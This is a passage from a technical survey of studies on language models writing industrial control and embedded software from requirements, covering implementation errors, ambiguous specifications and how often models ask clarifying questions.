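The automatic comparison flagged more differences in the choice of blocks. Most of these came from gaps or ambiguities in the narratives, which allowed several valid diagrams, so the researchers did not count them as errors. For this one measure, we can separate unclear requirements from the model's mistakes, and unclear requirements were the more common cause, even though engineers had already reviewed the narratives.

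The percentages are of little use for questions like those about the pump, because they cover only connections that belong to the control strategy. Each section generally had two to five of these, whereas a whole diagram had up to 68 connections. The researchers left out the "glue logic", the timers, arithmetic and logical conditions between the blocks, because engineers can build it in too many valid ways. They also did not run the diagrams against a simulated plant. They report that their simplified block library made some safety features, such as permitted ranges, hard to express, and that the model then improvised or omitted them. The reactor's 20% to 90% rule is one such feature, though the model set both limits correctly.

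Koziolek and colleagues put the labour saved at 94% to 96%. This is an estimate, and nobody timed engineers at work. They estimated that checking the meaning of a diagram takes a median of 42.8 minutes and that creating it by hand takes two to three times as long. With Spec2Control, they allowed five minutes for corrections:

1 − 5 / 85.6 = 94%

1 − 5 / 128.4 = 96%

They left out the 42.8 minutes of checking because engineers have to do it either way. If we add it to both sides, the saving is smaller:

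1 − 47.8 / 128.4 = 63%

1 − 47.8 / 171.2 = 72%

That would still save a lot of time, and the model costs only about $0.63 per section. But an engineer who creates a diagram by hand has to understand the narrative first, and may notice then that the reactor can never fill. The engineer would have used some of the saved time to think about what the plant should do. Checking may therefore take longer than before or catch fewer mistakes.

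### The same plants in operation

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the 65 sections into tasks in Structured Text and ran the resulting programs. They tested their own system, also called SemaPLC, and three earlier ones, but not Spec2Control. Averaged over seven models, SemaPLC's programs passed 82% of the checks on their text, such as whether they contained the right calls and numbers. When run, they scored an average of only 52 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program. That score is strict, because it counts a program that does not run as zero and penalises valid alternatives. Still, Spec2Control's percentages also come from inspecting diagrams without running them, so they may overstate how well its programs would control a plant.

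One task from the coking refinery, like the pump's stop button, depended on which signal took priority. The requirement called for a setpoint of 500 when a flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed, and it gave the failure priority. The program from Agents4PLC assigned the low-flow setpoint last, overwriting the one for sensor failure. An early version from SemaPLC used 2,500 in both situations, until a test run exposed the mistake. Both were implementation errors, since the requirement stated which setpoint to use.

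The robot maker KUKA already uses SemaPLC, which cut development time by an average of 45%, according to reports from its internal projects. This is well below ABB's estimate, but the two figures cover different work.

### Programs that compile and misbehave

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared the outputs of generated and existing programs after every scan. They collected 301 existing programs in Structured Text, with a median length of 29 lines, and wrote or adapted a requirement for each. Eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, wrote new programs from these requirements, both directly and through adapted versions of three earlier systems. A test system fed the same inputs to each new program and its original.

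Overall, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly. When GPT-5.5 wrote programs directly, 97% compiled and 84% behaved correctly. With direct generation, the eight models together got 87% of programs right when the original had at most 20 lines, but only 49% when it had more than 80. Newer models would probably do better.

One of GPT-4o's programs was supposed to move four stored bits along by one place and put a new bit at the front. In essence, it did this:

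`Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;`

Each assignment after `Q0 := D0` copies a value that the program has just overwritten, so the new bit fills all four places. Starting from 1111, a new 0 gives 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later a reset cleared all the bits, so the outputs agreed again. Checking only the final scan misses 62% of the behavioural failures that Chen and colleagues analysed, including this one.

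They sorted those 157 failures, from programs that five of the models wrote directly, by main cause:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Updating outputs | 43 | 27% |
| Arithmetic or limits | 35 | 22% |
| Timing or order of calls | 25 | 16% |
| Reset or priority | 15 | 10% |
| Keeping or overwriting stored values | 14 | 9% |
| Detecting a change in a signal | 13 | 8% |
| Starting values | 9 | 6% |
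| Numerical precision | 3 | 2% |

A reviewer attributed every failure except the three precision cases to implementation errors. Of all the failures, 63 (40%) involved timing, priority, stored values or starting values, which the pump requirement left open. The requirements in these tasks were meant to cover such points, but the models still got them wrong.

These results don't show that unclear requirements rarely cause faults, because two PLC engineers had already reviewed the requirements for clarity and compared them with the original programs. The list of causes also has no entry for unclear requirements, so if the engineers missed an ambiguity and a program followed the unintended reading, the fault would probably be counted under another cause, such as priority errors.

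### When the requirement is at fault

Other test sets needed substantial repair before use. Tu and colleagues had PLC engineers audit 117 tasks from the Agents4PLC benchmark, and the engineers found defective checks in 43. After further review, the team had revised 53 tasks, correcting wrong constants, contradictions and unsupported thresholds, and clarifying incomplete requirements. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) revised 18 of the 100 task descriptions in *PLCWorld* after four practitioners had read them. One description restricted what the machine could do before a start request but left unclear whether the program could switch on a drive without moving it.

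In real plants, specifications have caused more trouble than code. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%, and design and implementation of 15%, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The analysis is from 1995, but HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats it and says its lessons are still valid.

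These figures can be consistent with the 154 implementation errors out of 157. Chen and colleagues examined newly generated programs, whereas HSE examined incidents. Testing before a plant starts up removes many implementation errors, but tests based on a faulty specification don't catch its faults.

O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a plant whose designers wanted an alarm to sound whenever the firefighting water supply was unavailable. The alarm measured pressure. When somebody shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm didn't sound. A language model asked to "sound the alarm when the pressure is low" could write a program that meets this requirement but has the same flaw.

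Kim and colleagues connected generated programs to a simulated plant whose grippers and conveyors responded to the programs' commands. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment or space. In one easy task, a gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. According to the task description, a sensor signal confirmed that the receiver had the workpiece. The program used the signal as a sign that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. The signal could come only after the gripper opened, so the workpiece never moved.

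An adapted version of Agents4PLC generated both the program and the formal properties used to check it. The properties contained the same misreading, so the program passed the check. The task description was clear, so the fault was an implementation error, but only a simulated plant exposed it.

### What standard blocks settle

Control engineers seldom program a control function from scratch. They connect and configure blocks from extensively tested libraries, which the vehicle cases mostly lacked. About a dozen control strategies cover more than 95% of typical process control, according to Koziolek and colleagues, and the libraries support these strategies directly.

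A library block can settle some details that a requirement leaves open. A good motor block would normally determine whether the pump's stop button takes priority and what happens after a power cut, and would do so in the same way for every pump in the plant. It could not determine whether this pump should empty the pit or hold the water at a certain level. Blocks also introduce new choices. In ABB's simplified test library, the block that switches between a main and a reserve device has 17 inputs, and some commercial blocks have more than 50 parameters. An unconnected input takes a default value, which may not suit the plant.

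Blocks from different makers can also behave differently. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, point out that a timer for a Siemens controller will not compile on one from Mitsubishi Electric, and that their counters reset under different rules. The timer produces an error message, but a counter that resets at the wrong moment may not. When GPT-5 wrote programs for a Mitsubishi controller, 56% compiled if it had no extracts from the maker's documentation and 87% if it had them. Some programs that compiled still made little sense.

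Many plants also archive every input and output of their controllers, and these recordings can show how an existing machine behaves. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) had Claude reconstruct control programs from such recordings. For 43 of 47 programs, the reconstruction reproduced the recording exactly. But on inputs that trigger rare situations, average agreement with the original was 83%, and for one pulse generator it was 13%. In another test, Claude assumed that a timer ran for 1 second when it ran for 1.5, because the recording showed only a minimum. For 31 of the programs, adding a recording of rare situations raised agreement from 80% to 98% on new inputs of the same kind. An archive from the rainwater pit would show what happens when someone presses the stop button at high water only if someone had done so while it was recording.

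Standard blocks and archives narrow the gap between specification and intent mainly for questions that recur across plants or have already come up in the same plant. Neither describes the physical layout. Kersting and Benndorf gave their assistant the signal list, labels and existing programs of a small machine that sorts metal discs. They still had to explain where the magazines stood, which sensor value meant that a magazine was loaded, and that the belt carried the discs to the right.

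## What engineers add to a requirement before a model can use it

Kersting and Benndorf had to tell their assistant which way the belt ran, because that information wasn't in any of the files they gave it. Programmers who use language models at work routinely supply details like this. For *From Requirements to Code*, Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners at 14 companies between November 2024 and February 2025 to learn what they add and when. Two worked in the automotive industry, one in aerospace, and the others in fields such as banking, health and online retail.

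### From a requirement to a prompt

One interviewee, a health software developer, described asking GPT to "write a command interface for a Keithley", a multimeter that measures voltage, current and resistance. The request came from the developer's catalogue of requirements, and GPT had never produced anything ready to use from it.

The developer did not explain what was wrong with the code, but the request leaves a lot open. Keithley has sold many models, and they do not all connect the same way or accept the same commands. Somebody also has to decide which quantities to measure, how long to wait for a reply, and what to do when the voltage is too high for the selected range. In that case, many such meters return the number 9.9 × 10³⁷, which a program that doesn't check for it would store as a voltage.

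The interviewees had settled into a routine that avoids such requests:

1. The developer breaks the requirement into *programming tasks*, which are small pieces of work that include how to do something as well as what to achieve.
2. The developer selects the existing code that the model has to take into account.
3. For anything beyond routine code, the developer adds design decisions and architectural constraints, such as the company's rules for where software runs.
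4. The model receives all this in a prompt and writes code.
5. The developer inspects the code, corrects it by hand or rewords the prompt, and moves on to the next task.

Developers who do not know how to approach a task may first ask the model for solutions and then refine the task. Ullrich and colleagues call the first step unanimous, though they list only 12 of the 18 participants as confirming it. One developer wrote a technical specification for each requirement, including what should happen after invalid input. A software architect said that the breakdown "happens subconsciously" and that he would not write all the steps down.

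In the brake-light program, the decisions marked A to H would mostly fall into this first step. A programmer who turns the UN paragraph into tasks has to choose which deceleration to compare with 1.3 m/s², and the model then receives that choice as a fact. If the code works, the programmer deserves some of the credit. The choice may also go unrecorded, because none of the 18 documented their prompts for later reference. Some reused old chats or templates, but a colleague who later read the requirement and the code would not see the decisions made in between.

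The interviewees repeatedly mentioned adding the following information:

| Information | Interviewees | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language and libraries | 10 | The existing project |
| Business rules and algorithms | 7 | The requirement and the developer's knowledge of the field |
| Unit tests | 5 | The developer, or tests the project already has |
| Infrastructure and deployment | 4 | Company conventions |
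| Interfaces and data formats | 4 | Neighbouring software, or a device's manual |
| Existing code | No count given | The code base |

(Ullrich and colleagues give the counts but only some of the sources. The others are the likeliest ones.)

Most of these items help new code fit into an existing system, and the researchers defined useful code as code that fits in this way. Only the business rules and the tests directly concern what the program should do. The conventions can also hide ambiguities. At one company, "cloud-native" had a specific meaning that covered how an application should look and which systems it should run on. Without that explanation, a model would presumably use the broader, ordinary meaning.

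Adding every detail to the requirement doesn't solve the problem either. One developer remarked that a sufficiently specific prompt would get him the right code, but he would then no longer need the AI. This resembles the trade-off at Scania between writing a complete specification and writing the program.

### Agents that can read the whole project

The researchers found their interviewees through their own network, so the study shows that these practices exist but not how common they are. They also discarded themes that came up in only one interview. Only three interviewees came from the automotive and aerospace industries, so this rule could easily have excluded a practice specific to vehicle software.

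The tools have changed as well. Eight of the 18, including both automotive interviewees, used only a chat window, where the model's input is normally what the user pastes in. Many programmers now use *coding agents*, which are language models that can search a project's files, edit them and run commands. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), half of the respondents used such agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code.

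An agent can look up the programming language, the libraries, the existing functions and most interfaces. If it had access to the multimeter, it could probably also have sent the standard command that returns its make and model, downloaded the manual and read about 9.9 × 10³⁷. It would still not know what the measurements were for, or whether a test should stop or continue after a failed reading.

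Developers still give these agents written specifications. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 people who have agents work from such specifications and examined 266 public software projects. In most cases the agent now drafts the specification, and a person supplies the intent and corrects the draft. Three of the earlier interviewees had suggested a similar approach, in which the model breaks down the requirement and the developer edits the result.

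Engineers still add internal interfaces, domain rules and team conventions, because the agent cannot infer them. One engineer put a list of error codes into the design documents so that the agent would understand how two systems connect. The researchers had a language model classify a sample of 1,000 files and estimated that about 78% of the specifications also contained implementation details, although users of the two most popular tools are instructed to leave these out.

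Some participants realized what they had not yet decided when they read the agent's draft, which would have been useful for the pump in the rainwater pit. But most participants who used the tools and had not built one read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, leaving the review to agents removes the only step at which a person decides what the system should do.

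### Rules that nobody wrote down

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing information. *Implicit* context is unstated, but somebody could in principle infer it from other information. *Tacit* context is undocumented, and often nobody has consciously put it into words. Better search can help only with implicit context.

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent tasks from specialised software projects and let it read every file except the solutions. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent solved 19% of the tasks. When the researchers also gave it the source code of everything the correct solution used, the share rose only to about 23%.

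In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document search. Its code ran without an error message and failed every test, because it broke two unwritten rules of the project:

- The search wraps each query in a fixed template before converting it into numbers for comparison. The documents need the same template, or the two will not match properly.
- Other parts of the program look up their language model in a shared register. The new function has to add its model there, or those parts silently use a different one.

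The agent's log contained no sign that it had looked for either rule. A missing library produces an error message, but nothing in this task indicated that anything was missing.

Jiang and colleagues then had the agent practise by rewriting existing functions whose bodies they had removed, and ran the original and rewritten versions on the same inputs. The agent derived rules from the differences and later received them automatically whenever it opened the relevant code. The practice functions were different from those in the test. The share of solved tasks rose from 19% to 32% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 16% to 43% with GPT-5.5, but only from 26% to 27% with Qwen3.6-Plus. Two engineers sorted 75 of the rules. About a third were business rules, and most of the others concerned how parts of the program call each other or handle errors.

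Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge tacit, but it was implicit by the distinction above, because software recovered it from the code. These rules can carry over old mistakes, as can the Scania specification, which researchers based partly on existing code. The test projects were mostly AI software, so the percentages may not apply to a gearbox controller.

Some knowledge is not recorded in a usable form in any file. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies. It lists the reasons behind a design, historical constraints and project conventions as knowledge that often exists only in developers' heads. One interviewee said he has to ask a colleague why a piece of code is the way it is, but "the model has no way to ask". A current agent can ask its user,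 though the user may not know either.

The earlier cases contain several facts of this kind. An agent with access to Scania's brake-light program could find out what the lamps do at low voltage, but not whether anyone wanted them to do that. An agent also could not discover that a factory relies on its rainwater pit for firefighting unless someone had written it down.

Lyu and colleagues report that teams have two main remedies. They write recurring pitfalls and conventions into files the agent reads, and they have the agent stop instead of guessing so that a developer can find someone who knows the answer. In a survey of 80 people who build such agents, about 84% rated each remedy effective, though nobody measured how many mistakes the remedies prevented.

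Makers of embedded software, which runs inside devices, have started writing instruction files for agents. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, spoke to ten senior experts at four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. Teams there were writing files that covered the purpose of the code, its timing constraints and the hardware it depends on. One company shared its files among all developers and kept them under version control, but an engineer there said it had no process yet for storing prompts together with a record of the model that received them.

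### An assistant that fetches the requirements

At the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, software now collects much of the information given to the model. The assistant that Zinovyeva and colleagues tested there reads the requirement numbers cited in the comment above each function and looks up each requirement's full text in the company's database. It then adds any diagram of the intended behaviour, the descriptions of related functions and the coding rules.

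However, engineers had already divided the software into functions, described what each should do, fixed its inputs and outputs, and linked it to its requirements. The researchers also left out functions with incomplete descriptions. The model therefore starts from something like a programming task rather than a requirement that somebody still has to break down.

A printed example, probably simplified, shows what can remain unspecified even then. A function checks an engine against two requirements. The engine's speed must stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute "during normal operation", and the control unit must monitor the coolant and trigger protective measures above 110 °C. The code, which serves as a model answer in training, reports an error for any speed outside the range, which would include the few hundred revolutions per minute at which the starter motor turns the engine.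 Perhaps other software calls the function only during normal operation, which an engineer on the project would know.

In the accompanying diagram, the function checks the temperature only if the speed is valid, and the code follows the diagram. An engine that overheated while idling at 750 revolutions would therefore produce only a speed error. The second requirement has no exception for invalid speeds. The assistant can fetch both documents, but somebody still has to decide which takes priority, or confirm that another function covers the gap.

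The researchers had models rewrite 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, 574 in C and 248 in C++. They then counted how often each function broke patterns based on coding and architecture rules:

| Average violations per function | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B, rules in the prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
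| Qwen3-32B, also trained on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rules in the prompt | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues do not believe that the three models write better C than the engineers, even though the models score better on an automatic count of violations. A C function should use a pointer (the address of some data) only when the address is certain to be valid. The models add a check almost everywhere. The engineers often leave it out because they know that the calling function has already made sure, which is a good example of unwritten knowledge, but the count treats every missing check as a violation. Extra checks also take up memory and make it harder to calculate how long a function runs.

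The study does not report compiling or unit-testing the generated functions, or checking whether they meet their requirements, so it cannot show whether an engineer would have had to add anything to make them correct.

Six of the nine volunteers in the two-week trial said the assistant's code followed the rules always or most of the time, but only one of them chose "always". Four used the assistant daily and four rarely. The verification tool was the most used by only one mention, with four against three each for generating and editing. Still, these developers were checking code themselves, as the interviewees had done, and the assistant had mainly taken over the search for documents.

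### Loan products at BMW

Engineers can also put the knowledge into the model itself. *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation* (Chand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at BMW Financial Services, where the software handles products such as loans rather than controlling cars. Developers there describe each country's products in files written in a small in-house language, and a generator turns these files into Java and TypeScript. A new attribute in one file may require changes in several others.

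The researchers and experts in the language wrote 774 training examples. Each contained an instruction, the files before the change and the files after it. They then tested two small models on 105 further instructions and counted how often all the resulting files matched the expected ones exactly:

| What the model had to work with | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the current files | 37% | 8% |
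| The same, plus a summary of the language and one example | 45% | 17% |
| The instruction and files, after training on the 774 examples | 66% | 63% |

Writing the language's rules into the prompt helped less than showing the model hundreds of finished changes. Some conventions are probably easier to show than to state. Exact matching is strict because it rejects valid alternatives, but a single wrong word can stop the generator.

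Four developers who use the language every day ran the generator on 20 changes from the trained DeepSeek model. The generator accepted 18, including all those that created a new market or deleted something. The two it rejected were additions. In one, the model had invented an attribute type, and in the other it had put an attribute in a layer where the rules did not allow it. Each needed a one-line correction. Acceptance shows that the files follow the language's rules, but the generator would presumably also accept a valid entry that put a product in the wrong category.

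Here engineers contribute through the training examples instead of the prompt, and somebody will have to extend those examples when the language changes. People also still decide what to change, because each test instruction asked for a specific operation, such as adding an attribute or deleting a product. The reviewers rated the tool's usefulness at 4.5 out of 5. Their estimates of the time it would save in setting up a new market ranged from 5–10% for large markets, where one reviewer expected developers to correct much of the result by hand, to 80% if the model covered every function.

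## What models do when a requirement has more than one reading

Each instruction in the BMW tests asked for one specific change, so the models had little to misread. Other researchers have deliberately given models requirements that allow more than one program, to see which one the models write and whether they ask first. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called Orchid, which compares models on 1,304 short Python tasks, each with a clear version and four ambiguous ones.

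### Four types of ambiguity

Yang and colleagues count a requirement as ambiguous only if two plausible readings lead to programs that behave differently. Let F₁(x) and F₂(x) be the correct outputs for an input x under the two readings. Then there must be at least one input for which

F₁(x) ≠ F₂(x)

They distinguish four types:

- *Lexical* ambiguity: a word has several meanings.
- *Syntactic* ambiguity: the grammar of the sentence allows several meanings.
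- *Semantic* ambiguity: a phrase or whole sentence has several meanings.
- *Vagueness*: the requirement omits a necessary detail. This is underspecification under another name.

The industrial requirements in this table are invented:

| Type | Requirement | Input | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Sound the alarm when the pressure exceeds 5 bar. | 5.5 bar in absolute terms, or 4.5 bar above the surrounding air | Absolute pressure: alarm | Pressure above the surrounding air: no alarm |
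| Syntactic | Stop the conveyor if the gate is open or the belt is jammed and the motor is hot. | Gate open, belt free, motor cool | Open, or (jammed and hot): stops | (Open or jammed), and hot: keeps running |
| Semantic | Remove repeated alarms from the list. | A, B, B, C | Keep one of each: A, B, C | Drop every alarm that repeats: A, C |
| Vagueness | Display the average of the three temperature sensors. | 70 °C, 72 °C, and 0 °C from a broken sensor | All sensors: 47 °C | Working sensors only: 71 °C |

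The alarm list is adapted from an Orchid task, in which a function has to remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. For 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 it could return 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Orchid's example of syntactic ambiguity is "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", where "it" may be the sorted list or the original one. For 4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1, the first reading gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second gives 4, 3, 1, 2, 5.

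In the lexical example, a function must pick out the strings that contain a given "pattern". The pattern is `a*` and the strings are aaa, aa, a and b. A program that searches for the literal text `a*` finds nothing. Another program treats the pattern as a regular expression, a search notation in which `a*` means any number of a's. According to the paper, it returns aaa, aa and a. The printed program would also return b, though, because "any number" includes zero. The paper's answer would be right if the whole string had to fit the pattern, a third reading that the researchers seem to have missed.

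### What the ambiguity cost

The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the clear requirements to make them ambiguous. People then checked the results for 328 tasks one by one, which took more than 246 hours. They did not check the other 976 this way. Half of the checked tasks come from HumanEval, a public collection of small programming exercises, and half from BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely more on software libraries.

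Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, wrote five programs for each version. On average, the share of programs that passed all tests was 7.2 percentage points lower for ambiguous versions. This table covers the 328 checked tasks and averages over the four types:

| Model | HumanEval, clear | Fall in points | Share of score lost | BigCodeBench, clear | Fall in points | Share of score lost |
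|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 34% | 4.2 | 12% | 6% | 1.2 | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 69% | 5.6 | 8% | 43% | 2.2 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 6.2 | 8% | 48% | 4.8 | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 | 77% | 12.7 | 17% | 41% | 3.5 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 7.8 | 11% | 45% | 29.3 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 2.8 | 4% | 34% | 4.2 | 12% |

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that ambiguity hurts highly advanced models most is doubtful, because a model that solves 6% of the tasks cannot lose 29 points. CodeLlama, the weakest model, lost a larger share of its starting score than four of the five others on both sets.

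The conclusion depends mostly on GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench. GPT-4's score fell by 28 to 31 points there with every type of ambiguity, but by only 4 to 13 points on HumanEval with the same four types. Such similar drops on BigCodeBench look more like a technical problem, perhaps in how the test software read GPT-4's answers, than like four kinds of misunderstanding. Excluding GPT-4, the average drop over all 1,304 tasks is about 3.6 points.

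Part of the loss also comes from missing information that no reader, human or model, could have supplied. In one task, the original requirement asks for the product of the *odd* digits of a number, while the ambiguous version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526, a program that follows the ambiguous version returns 3 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 180, but the tests expect 3 × 5 = 15. The sensible response would be to ask, or perhaps to return 180, since nothing in the sentence suggests that a word is missing.

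But the losses are smaller than one would expect if the requirements were really open. If every ambiguous version had two equally plausible readings, a flawless programmer who couldn't ask would choose the tested one half the time and lose half the score. Most of the models lost far less. Some were probably trained on the public exercises, and the tasks also contain hints. The function in the "pattern" example is named `filter_by_substring`, which makes the regular-expression reading very unlikely.

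### Repeated runs and direct questions

The researchers also compared the five programs that a model wrote for the same requirement, counting two programs as different if their results differed on at least one test. In a separate experiment, they asked each model whether the requirement was ambiguous. These are the results for the HumanEval tasks:

| Model | Called the ambiguous version ambiguous | Called the clear version ambiguous | Two programs differed, ambiguous version | Two programs differed, clear version |
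|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 64% | 28% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 | 97% | 94% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 63% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 87% | 82% | 22% | 6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 32% | 29% | 39% | 24% |

(The paper gives the share of warnings that were right, from which the second column of percentages follows.)

About half of each model's warnings were right. A model that called every requirement ambiguous would have done as well, since half of the requirements in each comparison were ambiguous. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, though, because nobody made sure that the original exercises were free of gaps.

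The models were also poor at locating ambiguity, though less so than the paper suggests. It reports that they rarely located the ambiguous words in more than 23% of cases, but that figure excludes answers that also offered possible readings or a clarifying question. If we include those answers, Claude 3.5 located 25% of the syntactic ambiguities in the BigCodeBench tasks and 67% of the semantic ones. Newer models may do better.

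### Whether models ask

A model that suspects a gap can ask about it, and several studies have measured how often this happens and whether it helps.

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 contest problems. The model could write the program or ask questions one at a time. If a question matched a deleted piece, a simulated user supplied it. Otherwise the user replied that there was no ambiguity on that point.

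The problems needed 1.65 clarifying questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, GPT-5 asked 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were not about the missing information. When one piece of information was missing, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked for it in 30% of cases. When two were missing, no model asked for both in more than 8% of cases. Some models were good at noticing missing units or a missing number of decimal places, but models rarely asked about the order of events or how to break a tie. Extra reasoning before answering did not make Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask more questions.

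These figures probably understate the models' judgement, because some of the deleted pieces were unnecessary. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The researchers deleted a sentence stating that the stack always has a card to remove, which follows from these numbers. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. This was an implementation error, since the problem still specified 100 cards. In another printed failure, the researchers deleted a sample answer, but the text still asked for the *shortest* solution and the program did not find it.

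Models seem to ask many more questions when they are told to look for gaps. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) encouraged eleven coding systems to ask clarifying questions about 2,250 incomplete tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 85% of the key questions in its first reply, although it had asked almost nothing about the contest problems. Over a whole conversation, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details, and CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. The two sets of tasks differ, so we can't attribute all of Claude's improvement to the instruction.

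*ClarEval* also reports that GPT-4o solved 9% of ambiguous tasks, and 89% after the researchers supplied the missing information. The tasks apparently come from HumanEval, and Orchid's ambiguous versions of HumanEval tasks lowered GPT-4's score by only 8 points. Much of the difference comes from how much information the researchers removed. One of the three kinds of gap in *ClarEval* is a missing goal, and a programmer who doesn't know what a function is for is unlikely to write it correctly.

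Models can ask clarifying questions that don't help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports and let a model question a simulated user before a coding agent attempted the repair. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were about the removed information. Good questions were about things a user can see or do, such as "Share the stack trace" (the list of calls that led to a crash). A typical bad question was about the internal order of execution.

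Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to ask questions that were answerable and likely to matter. It needed three questions per report instead of GPT-5's five, and the agent did about equally well. When they left answerability out of the training, the agent did hardly better than with no questions. Error messages seemed to be the most valuable missing information in these reports. That won't be true for a new brake-light module, which has no error messages yet, but answerability should still matter. A plant operator can say whether a pump should restart after a power cut, but probably not which variable should keep its value.

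### Models of late 2026

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most realistic test of recent models. Its 100 tasks are built from real commissions on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The models had to question a simulated client and then write the software alone. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

Even with instructions to ask, the models ended their questioning when the client had fully revealed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. They could work out some of the others from the files they had. Two smaller models also tried the tasks with no questions and with complete requirements, which shows how much the answers were worth:

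| Study | Model that asked | Success without questions | Success after questions | Success with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClarifyCodeBench* | GPT-5 | not given | 41% | 53% |
| *ClarifyCodeBench* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | not given | 39% | 50% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | GPT-5 | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Their trained model | 22% | 37% | 42% |
| *SWE-Clar* | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
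| *SWE-Clar* | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Where scores exist with full information, with information missing, and with information missing but questions allowed, asking questions recovered between half and three quarters of the drop in score caused by the missing information. The very low scores without questions in *SWE-Clar* need some care, because the tests could only run programs that used a particular input and output format, and the models often had to ask what it was.

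Asking questions early worked better than asking them along the way. When GPT-5.6 Luna could alternate between asking questions and programming, its success rate dropped from 49% to 26%. The researchers suspect that the model confused outdated assumptions with the client's current requirements.

Even the newest models seldom ask clarifying questions unless prompted to. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for a user rather than program. In information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% one the user had already stated. *AM-Bench* (2026) also found that agents asked few questions when the limits on what they may do were unclear, and estimated that asking improved compliance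 only slightly.

### Disagreement between programs

Comparing several programs for the same requirement, as DiffKemp did with the steering backup at Scania, can also reveal an ambiguity. In Orchid's results, two programs that Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote for the same requirement differed almost four times as often when the requirement was ambiguous as when it was clear. When asked directly whether a requirement was ambiguous, the model gave nearly the same answers for clear and ambiguous ones, so its programs were better evidence of ambiguity than its own judgment.

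Because a model chooses its words partly at random, a requirement with two likely readings will lead to some programs that follow one and some that follow the other. Suppose that each program follows the first reading with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The probability that all *k* programs follow the same reading is

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

For ten programs, this is 0.2% when *p* = 0.5, so the ambiguity will almost certainly show. When *p* = 0.95, it is 60%, so the ambiguity will probably stay hidden.

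The formula has no term for what the user wanted. A strong preference for one reading comes from the model's training text, so ten programs can agree because the requirement is clear or because the model usually produces that reading. This is how Richter and Papadakis could find so many tasks where all ten programs were identical and wrong. If the user wanted the reading that the model chooses 5% of the time, ten agreeing programs will almost certainly all be wrong.

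Programs can also produce the same outputs because the test inputs never cover a case where the readings differ. The two rainwater pump programs behave identically while the water rises and differ only when the level falls or someone presses the stop button.

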